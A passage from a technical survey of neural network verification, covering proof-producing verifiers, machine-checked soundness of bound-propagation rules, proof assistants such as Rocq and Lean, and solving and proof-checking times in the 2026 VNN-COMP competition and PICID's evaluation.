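This part of the proof has no case splits, so it should stay fairly small even when the search is long. The checker receives both networks, so it doesn't have to choose which neurons to merge. It can also use exact arithmetic, since it has little to compute.

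The two parts combine into one proof only if Marabou's query describes the same abstract network as the soundness proof. The paper's sample encodings apparently break this condition by using [−0.05, 0.45], which the paper gives elsewhere as the output range, instead of the bias interval [−0.55, −0.45]. Marabou could produce a valid proof for such a query, but it would be about the wrong network. A checker therefore has to confirm that the query matches the abstract network, as well as checking each part.

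The example proves only that the abstraction is sound. The stated output range includes negative values, so interval bounds alone don't settle the query, and the paper doesn't include a Marabou proof for the reduced network.

The paper is described as work in progress and contains no implementation or measurements. CORA's entry for the 2026 competition still mentions no proofs. Elboher and colleagues expect abstraction to make proofs considerably smaller because the abstract network has fewer neurons. This is plausible, but the gain may be modest for ReLU networks, because the neurons that CORA removes from them are probably mostly stable, and a verifier never has to split on stable neurons. Removing them would shorten each Farkas vector but might not change the number of leaves much.

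### Proving a rule once

Backward propagation applies the same few rules to every neuron, so a proof of a rule covers every network. For the upper line of the triangle, one has to show that

max(b, 0) ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

whenever l < 0 < u and l ≤ b ≤ u. If b is negative, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0. If b is zero or positive, the right side minus the left side equals −l(u − b)/(u − l), which is also at least 0. This proof makes no reference to any particular weights or inputs.

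The same approach can expose mistakes. Suppose a developer left out the −l and wrote h ≤ ub/(u − l). With l = −1, u = 1 and b = 1, the rule would give h ≤ ½, although the neuron outputs 1. An automatic solver can find such values, so the developer would learn of the error before running the verifier on any network.

A language presented at the programming conference OOPSLA in 2025 lets developers define a verifier's rules and automatically certify that they are sound. Elboher and colleagues report that its creators evaluated it on several verifiers, and that it focuses on those that enclose activation functions between linear bounds, as CROWN and DeepPoly do. They suggest that their own rules for merged neurons could be written in it.

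Proving a rule correct adds nothing to the running time of a query, however many cases the verifier processes. But the proof doesn't cover the program that implements the rule. If the program reads the range of the wrong neuron, it can compute a false bound even though the rule is correct.

Rounding can cause the same problem. With l = −1 and u = 2, the upper line has slope 2/3. A program that keeps four decimal places and rounds down would use 0.6666, so at b = 2 the line would reach only 0.6666 × 3 = 1.9998, while the neuron outputs 2. Actual floating-point errors are much smaller, but a proof that assumes exact real arithmetic doesn't cover them either.

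### Verifiers written in proof assistants

To cover the program as well, a developer can write the verifier in a proof assistant, a system that checks every step of a proof with a small trusted core. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) took an early step toward this in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, using the proof assistant now called Rocq. A piecewise affine function divides its inputs into finitely many regions and is a linear function plus a constant on each. Aleksandrov and Völlinger showed in Coq that ReLU has this form, wrote a transformation that turns a whole network into one piecewise affine function, and proved that the result computes the same outputs as the network.

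On its allowed inputs, the running example becomes a function with two pieces, z = 0 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 and z = 0 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. Coq's built-in procedure for linear arithmetic can then rule out z ≥ ¼ on each piece. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and this transformation computes the pieces without first using bounds to rule any out. Aleksandrov and Völlinger suggest using Coq as a fallback for queries on which automated provers fail.

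Both researchers also worked on Rocq-NN-Roll, which is on the *Accepted Papers* list for the 2026 conference on computer-aided verification (CAV). According to its title, it soundly verifies hyperproperties, which compare several runs of a network. A hyperproperty might require that any two inputs within ε of each other give outputs within δ, whereas local robustness compares each input with one fixed reference input. Rocq-NN-Roll handles only a few neurons, while Isac and colleagues produced proofs for ACAS Xu networks with 300.

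A verifier is easier to prove correct if its method is simple. One simple method uses a Lipschitz bound L, which limits how much the right class's lead over any other class can change per unit of change in the input. If the right class leads every other class by more than Lε at the reference image, no change of size ε or less can alter the classification. Checking this condition takes some arithmetic but no case splits.

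The bounds can be very loose, though. Each hidden neuron in the running example changes by at most as much as x does, which gives L = 3. Since z = 0 at x = 0, the method proves only z ≤ 3 on [−1, 1], a weaker bound than even interval propagation's z ≤ 2.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines how this kind of method behaves when the network runs in floating point. Murray formalises the results in Rocq and tests the approach on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which are far larger than a few neurons. Unlike a complete verifier given enough time, the method can't settle every query.

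Other projects use a proof assistant to reason about a larger system and rely on an external verifier to check the network. Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network should do, can translate its specifications into the proof assistants Rocq and Agda. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), the Rocq translation represents the network as a function with hidden weights and adds axioms asserting that the network has the verified properties.

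The only support for these axioms is the answer from a verifier such as Marabou. If that answer is wrong, Rocq can't detect the error and will accept any theorem about the whole system that follows from it. A checked proof of the answer would support the axiom much better. PICID's proofs might eventually serve this purpose, but so far only some of the rules in their format can be translated into Rocq.

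### Checking CROWN-style bounds in Lean

Producing and checking a proof for each answer takes time and storage, but it can catch coding and rounding errors in the verifier, because the checker examines only the result. Desmartin and colleagues combined this approach with program verification by using Imandra to prove a checker for Farkas vectors correct.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to bound propagation, using Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. It represents a network as a graph of operations, such as linear layers and ReLUs, and gives each operation a precise mathematical meaning. The same graph can use exact real numbers for proofs, 32-bit numbers for running the network, or intervals and linear bounds for verification.

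TorchLean can compute interval and CROWN-style bounds itself, and it can check certificates from external solvers. Lean checks these certificates against its own definition of the network, so a bug in the solver's GPU code should lead to a rejected certificate. TorchLean can also run its own networks on a GPU, but it treats the GPU routines as unverified outside code.

Using one definition to run and verify the network addresses possible mismatches between the verified and deployed versions, a problem the other approaches mostly leave open. Developers usually write a network in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and export it to a file for the verifier. George and colleagues point out that some export methods record only the operations executed in one run, so they can miss branches that the run didn't take. The exported network might also pad the edges of an image differently from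 the deployed one. A proof could then be correct for the exported file but not apply to the deployed network, and neither an abstract proof nor a proved bound rule would detect the mismatch.

George and colleagues tested TorchLean on robustness and control problems and on selected queries in the style of VNN-COMP. A full Lean version of α,β-CROWN is still in progress, so TorchLean doesn't yet provide checked proofs for the leading verifier's searches. Those proofs would also need a record of the splits, the multipliers for the split constraints, and a justification for every cut. Activation pattern trees already record the splits. If each leaf also stored the slopes and multipliers, a checker could in principle confirm it with one backward pass instead of solving a mixed-integer program. The checker would still have to check the hidden neurons' ranges, but it could do this once for all leaves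 if the verifier had kept the ranges fixed.

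## What each design costs in running time

The time a verifier needs for an UNSAT answer is roughly the number of cases it processes times the average time per case. A verifier that produces proofs also has to write them, and checking comes on top:

time to a checked answer ≈ cases × time per case + proof writing + proof checking.

Most techniques reduce one source of running time and increase another. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases but take longer to compute. Proof minimisation makes the search slightly longer but proof checking shorter. Starting the program and simplifying the query add a fixed amount of time, which matters mainly for easy queries.

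### When fast bounds win

Suppose one verifier takes 0.1 milliseconds per case, while another computes more precise bounds and takes 50 milliseconds. Writing and checking a proof takes either of them another 3 milliseconds per case. These numbers are invented.

| Query | Bounds | Cases | Solving | Proof writing and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fast | 10,000 | 1 s | 30 s |
| Easy | Precise | 200 | 10 s | 0.6 s |
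| Hard | Fast | 100 million | 10,000 s | 300,000 s |
| Hard | Precise | 20,000 | 1,000 s | 60 s |

The precise bounds take 500 times as long per case, so they save solving time only if they reduce the number of cases by more than a factor of 500. They reduce it by a factor of 50 on the easy query, where the fast bounds are faster overall, and by a factor of 5,000 on the hard query, where the precise bounds are. If precise bounds close every branch of the tree k levels earlier, the tree shrinks by a factor of about 2ᵏ, so to break even here they must close branches about nine levels earlier, which is impossible in a shallow tree.

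Proofs shift the balance towards precise bounds. The time to write and check a refutation doesn't depend much on how quickly the verifier found it, so a verifier that gets through huge numbers of cases pays for each of them again. In the example, the fast bounds lose even on the easy query once the user wants a checked proof. (This assumes a proof with a refutation for every leaf. In a phase-only proof, the time per leaf depends on how much work the verifier left to the checker.)

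The Clip-and-Verify experiments by Zhou and colleagues include an example of each outcome. Complete clipping made each case take about 20 times as long on the lsnc benchmark and 3.7 times as long on nn4sys, but it removed enough cases to save time only on lsnc. Without clipping, the speed was about 1.2 million cases a second on lsnc and 2,800 on nn4sys. The lsnc network has 275 parameters, while those in nn4sys have between 33,000 and 37 million.

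### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP offers the broadest comparison of solving times, because the organisers run all the tools themselves. The competition, last held in Lisbon in July 2026, ranks tools by how many queries they solve within the time limits. Earlier editions also gave a bonus for fast answers, but Kaulen and colleagues dropped it in 2025, so a tool that needs 100 seconds for an ACAS Xu query now scores as much as one that needs two.

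The regular track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks, with fairly short time limits that averaged 141 seconds per query. Teams could choose from three machines of equal cost. One had 64 virtual CPU cores and no GPU, and the other two had fewer cores and a GPU each. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the same type of GPU machine. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

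The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the regular track. "Wrong" includes SAT answers without a valid counterexample.

| Place | Tool | Place in 2025 | Machine | Score | SAT | UNSAT | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1 | GPU | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | – | GPU | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 3 | GPU | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
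| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2 | GPU | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 5 | GPU | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 4 | GPU | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | – | GPU | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | – | GPU | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | – | CPU | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | – | GPU | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 6 | CPU | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
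| 12 | SobolBox | 7 | CPU | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | – | GPU | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck came within 3% of its score. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming with a GPU branch-and-bound search, and its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers conclude, as they did the year before, that GPU-based linear bound propagation inside branch and bound works best. Bright uses the same kind of bounds and came only seventh, but it is still in development and supports fewer types of network.

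NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth with the same version of its code, so the drop must have come from changes in its competitors, the benchmarks or the rules. It solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP queries correctly, which would have earned 89.2 points, but 86 wrong results reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. With those points it would probably have finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

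ACT's results on the vision transformer benchmark look suspicious because ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT got full points and α,β-CROWN's score for the benchmark dropped to 61.5. ACT's answers may be correct, but Marabou's similar results in 2023 were unsound.

### Where the designs differ

SuperSimple never splits a case, so its results show what an attack and one round of bounds can solve on their own. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many UNSAT answers. Some of the missing UNSAT answers may be due to running on a CPU, but most of them probably need a search.

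The next table shows how many queries six of the tools solved on nine benchmarks. The benchmarks are ordered by the share of queries that SuperSimple solved, so those at the bottom depend most on search or on bounds better than SuperSimple's. A dash means that the tool either didn't take part or solved nothing.

| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum | SuperSimple |
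|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 150 | 149 | 146 | 126 | 87 | 149 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 963 | 1,047 | 897 | 841 | 823 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 99 | 31 | 65 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 183 | 186 | 184 | 183 | 92 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 120 | 108 | 94 | – | – | 52 |
| Certified training | 60 | 38 | 20 | 16 | – | – | 11 |
| cifar100 | 200 | 160 | 137 | 119 | – | – | 33 |
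| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 121 | 163 | – | 22 | 26 |
| lsnc | 80 | 80 | – | 8 | – | – | – |

The malware benchmark is a weak test of search, because a tool without any search solves all but one query. SAT ReLU is too easy to show an advantage for clause learning, because NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and Bright each solved all 100 queries. Clause learning might be expected to help most on this benchmark, since it encodes logic formulas as networks.

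lsnc shows the strength of many fast bounds. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries in under half a minute each, and no other tool proved a single UNSAT answer there. The network has six inputs, so a verifier can split the input box into millions of tiny pieces if it can process them fast enough.

The order in the middle of the ranking depends on the type of network. NeuralSAT did better than PyRAT by 18 queries on the image classifiers in cifar100, but worse by 42 on nn4sys.

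ReluSplitter shows that two networks computing the same function can take different amounts of time to verify. It rewrites the network in an existing query so that some stable neurons become unstable, which gives the verifier more cases to consider without changing the network's outputs. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten queries and allows three times as long for the rewritten ones. SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 UNSAT answers, while α,β-CROWN proved them all.

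The certified-training benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries, and about 5% timed out after 1,000 seconds. He then chose 60 queries by how long α,β-CROWN had taken, including 18 that had timed out. This selection gives a useful range of difficulty, but it also guarantees that α,β-CROWN can solve 42 of the 60 given enough time. There is no such guarantee for other tools, so the comparison somewhat favours α,β-CROWN.

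Verifiers with equal scores took different amounts of time on individual ACAS Xu queries. The first 45 queries are apparently Property 1 on each of the 45 networks. Reluplex spent four and a half days on that property in 2017 and still timed out on four networks. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each query. nnenum took between 1 and 78 seconds, as one would expect if the number of cases varies a lot between networks. NeuralSAT took about 11 seconds on most queries, however easy they were, which suggests that it runs some fixed stage first.

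These times apparently exclude start-up, which the organisers measured on trivial networks. Start-up took between 0.9 seconds (nnenum) and 10.9 seconds (ACT), with α,β-CROWN at 5.6 and PyRAT at 7.5. Someone who runs PyRAT on one ACAS Xu query would therefore spend most of the time waiting for the program to start. The organisers are considering a batch mode for future editions, which could let many queries share one start-up.

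### What proofs add

The competition doesn't require proofs for UNSAT answers, so its results don't measure how much running time they add. The most useful figures come from the evaluation of PICID, in which Isac and colleagues ran several proof-producing tools on machines without GPUs. They limited each query to 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and the MNIST digit classifiers, and to 30 minutes for cersyve and safeNLP. The parallel version of PICID used 16 cores, and Carcara checked the proofs on a single thread.

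Two versions of Marabou served as baselines, one with its native proofs and one with Alethe proofs. The times below are averages over UNSAT queries that all the tools in that benchmark solved.

| Benchmark | Tool | UNSAT answers | Accepted proofs | Solving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 180 queries | Marabou, native proofs | 87 | not checked | 366 s | – |
| | Marabou, Alethe proofs | 82 | 82 | 522 s | 395 s |
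| | PICID | 95 | 94 | 226 s | 114 s |
| | PICID, parallel | 110 | 98 | 128 s | 288 s |
| | NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 | 49 s | 731 s |
| cersyve, 20 queries | Marabou, native proofs | 8 | not checked | 104 s | – |
| | Marabou, Alethe proofs | 7 | 5 | 174 s | 103 s |
| | PICID | 8 | 5 | 64 s | 27 s |
| | PICID, parallel | 10 | 6 | 30 s | 27 s |
| safeNLP, 1,080 queries | Marabou, native proofs | 209 | not checked | 60 s | – |
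| | Marabou, Alethe proofs | 202 | 156 | 94 s | 62 s |
| | PICID | 246 | 200 | 19 s | 10 s |
| | PICID, parallel | 263 | 216 | 9 s | 15 s |
| MNIST, 540 queries | Marabou, native proofs | 165 | not checked | 290 s | – |
| | Marabou, Alethe proofs | 165 | 157 | 343 s | 8 s |
| | PICID | 209 | 201 | 75 s | 3 s |
| | PICID, parallel | 215 | 207 | 50 s | 8 s |

**Writing the proof.** Isac and colleagues report that Marabou takes 1.18 to 1.6 times as long on UNSAT queries when it produces Alethe proofs, although their averages for cersyve give a factor of nearly 1.7. The extra time goes into writing the file and converting each Farkas vector with arbitrary-precision arithmetic. On SAT queries the factor is between 1.02 and 2, and the extra work is wasted because a counterexample makes the proof useless. The baseline already records native proofs, so these factors measure only the change of format.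 On UNSAT queries, PICID's faster search saves more time than the change of format adds.

**Detailed or phase-only proofs.** On the shared ACAS Xu queries, NeuralSAT took an average of 49 seconds to solve a query and 731 to check its proof, while parallel PICID took 128 and 288. Adding the averages gives about 780 seconds for NeuralSAT and 416 for parallel PICID. NeuralSAT's longer checking time is expected because its proofs leave much of the work to the checker.

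The comparison has several weaknesses. PICID's own developers ran it, and they could generate NeuralSAT proofs only for this benchmark. NeuralSAT normally runs on a GPU. The average checking times can't cover exactly the same queries, because the shared set seems to consist of the 82 queries that Marabou solved with Alethe proofs, and NeuralSAT produced only 80 proofs in total. The number of accepted proofs is more reliable, and PICID clearly leads on that measure.

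Using 16 cores made PICID only 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast on the shared UNSAT queries. If all the cores were busy, the total computing work rose by a factor of 7 to 11. Checking also took longer, except on cersyve, where the time hardly changed. Isac and colleagues suspect that checking slows down because the workers write separate pieces of proof without sharing clauses. On ACAS Xu, solving and checking together took about 340 seconds with the ordinary version and 416 with the parallel one, so the ordinary version is the better choice for a user who needs a checked answer. On the other three benchmarks, the parallel version still took less time in total.

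Writing proofs slows verification by less than a factor of two, but PICID also doesn't use the bound propagation that makes the leading tools fast. The table doesn't show how much this slows PICID, because both versions of Marabou in it had proofs switched on.

The competition gives a rough idea of how much detailed proofs slow verification. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN gave 418 UNSAT answers with a limit of 20 seconds per query, while parallel PICID gave 263 with a limit of 30 minutes. On ACAS Xu, three tools solved every query within 116 seconds, while parallel PICID left 25 of its 180 queries unsolved after 90 minutes each. The machines were different, and the safeNLP queries may not be identical because the benchmark is a random selection. Still, differences this large suggest that detailed proofs add time mainly because they require slower methods, rather than because the proofs have to be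 written down.

### Why speed-ups from different papers don't combine

Average times can be misleading if they cover only the queries that each tool solved. On ACAS Xu, Marabou averaged 592 seconds per UNSAT answer with native proofs and 522 with Alethe proofs, even though Alethe proofs are longer. The Alethe version solved five fewer queries, probably slow ones, which would lower its average. PICID was more than twice as fast on the shared queries, but its average was higher, at 631 seconds, because it solved more difficult queries.

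Wizwand, a website that collects published results, provides a more extreme example. Its page *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* lists CORA first, with 22.88 seconds for two verified properties, and α,β-CROWN seventh, with 1,580.66 seconds for 194. The times are totals, so solving more queries makes a tool look slower. On the site's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* page, PyRAT comes second with 15 verified properties, ahead of three entries that each verified 40.

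Averages over shared queries avoid this problem but leave out the hardest queries, where the tools may differ most. On ACAS Xu, the shared set excludes at least 53 of the 135 queries that NeuralSAT proved. The competition reports also include cactus plots, which show how many queries each tool solved within a given running time. These plots are harder to misread because failing on slow queries doesn't improve a tool's result.

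Time limits also hide differences between tools. Under a 90-minute limit, a tool that would need two hours and one that would need two years both count as timeouts. If an old tool times out on most queries, the speed-up measured on the rest may be a poor guide to the speed-up on the hard ones. Changing the limit can change the ranking, because a tool with a long fixed stage at the start does badly under a 20-second limit but may do well under a longer one.

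Multiplying speed-ups from different papers doesn't give the speed-up of a combined tool when the baselines and queries differ. NARv was up to 26.6 times as fast as the older merging tool CEGAR-NN, and PICID was up to 5 times as fast as Marabou with Alethe proofs, but a combination of the two would not necessarily be 133 times as fast as either baseline.

Two techniques may remove the same cases, even if both were measured against the same baseline. Suppose, in another invented example, that tighter bounds and learned clauses each eliminate 80% of the cases in a search when used alone. Multiplying the remaining fractions would predict that 4% of the cases remain when both are used. If both eliminate the same cases, 20% remain, and the verifier spends time running both techniques. A faster search also doesn't shorten the proof check, as the parallel version of PICID shows.

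Speed-ups from a single technique can also vary considerably. In the 2025 competition report, the α,β-CROWN team says that Clip-and-Verify can reduce running time by over 50% for networks that certify the stability of a controller. The published lsnc results, which cover networks of this type, show a 27% reduction. Both figures may be correct, since the gain depends on the queries and settings.

High scores in the competition also partly reflect skilled tuning, because teams choose parameters for each benchmark before they see the final queries. NeuralSAT's developers say they don't tune its parameters at all, which may put it at a disadvantage but could make its results a better guide for ordinary users. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future editions include less tuning and fixed benchmarks for measuring progress from year to year.

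A ranking also doesn't show which queries each tool solved. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* measured how much each verifier adds to a group of others, and found that the best ones complement each other more than any one of them dominates. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN, another verifier, were both competitive on fully connected networks, yet each solved many queries that the other couldn't. Given α,β-CROWN's lead in 2026, other tools can add less on the competition's benchmarks, but someone with a different kind of network may still do better by trying two tools than by relying on the overall winner.
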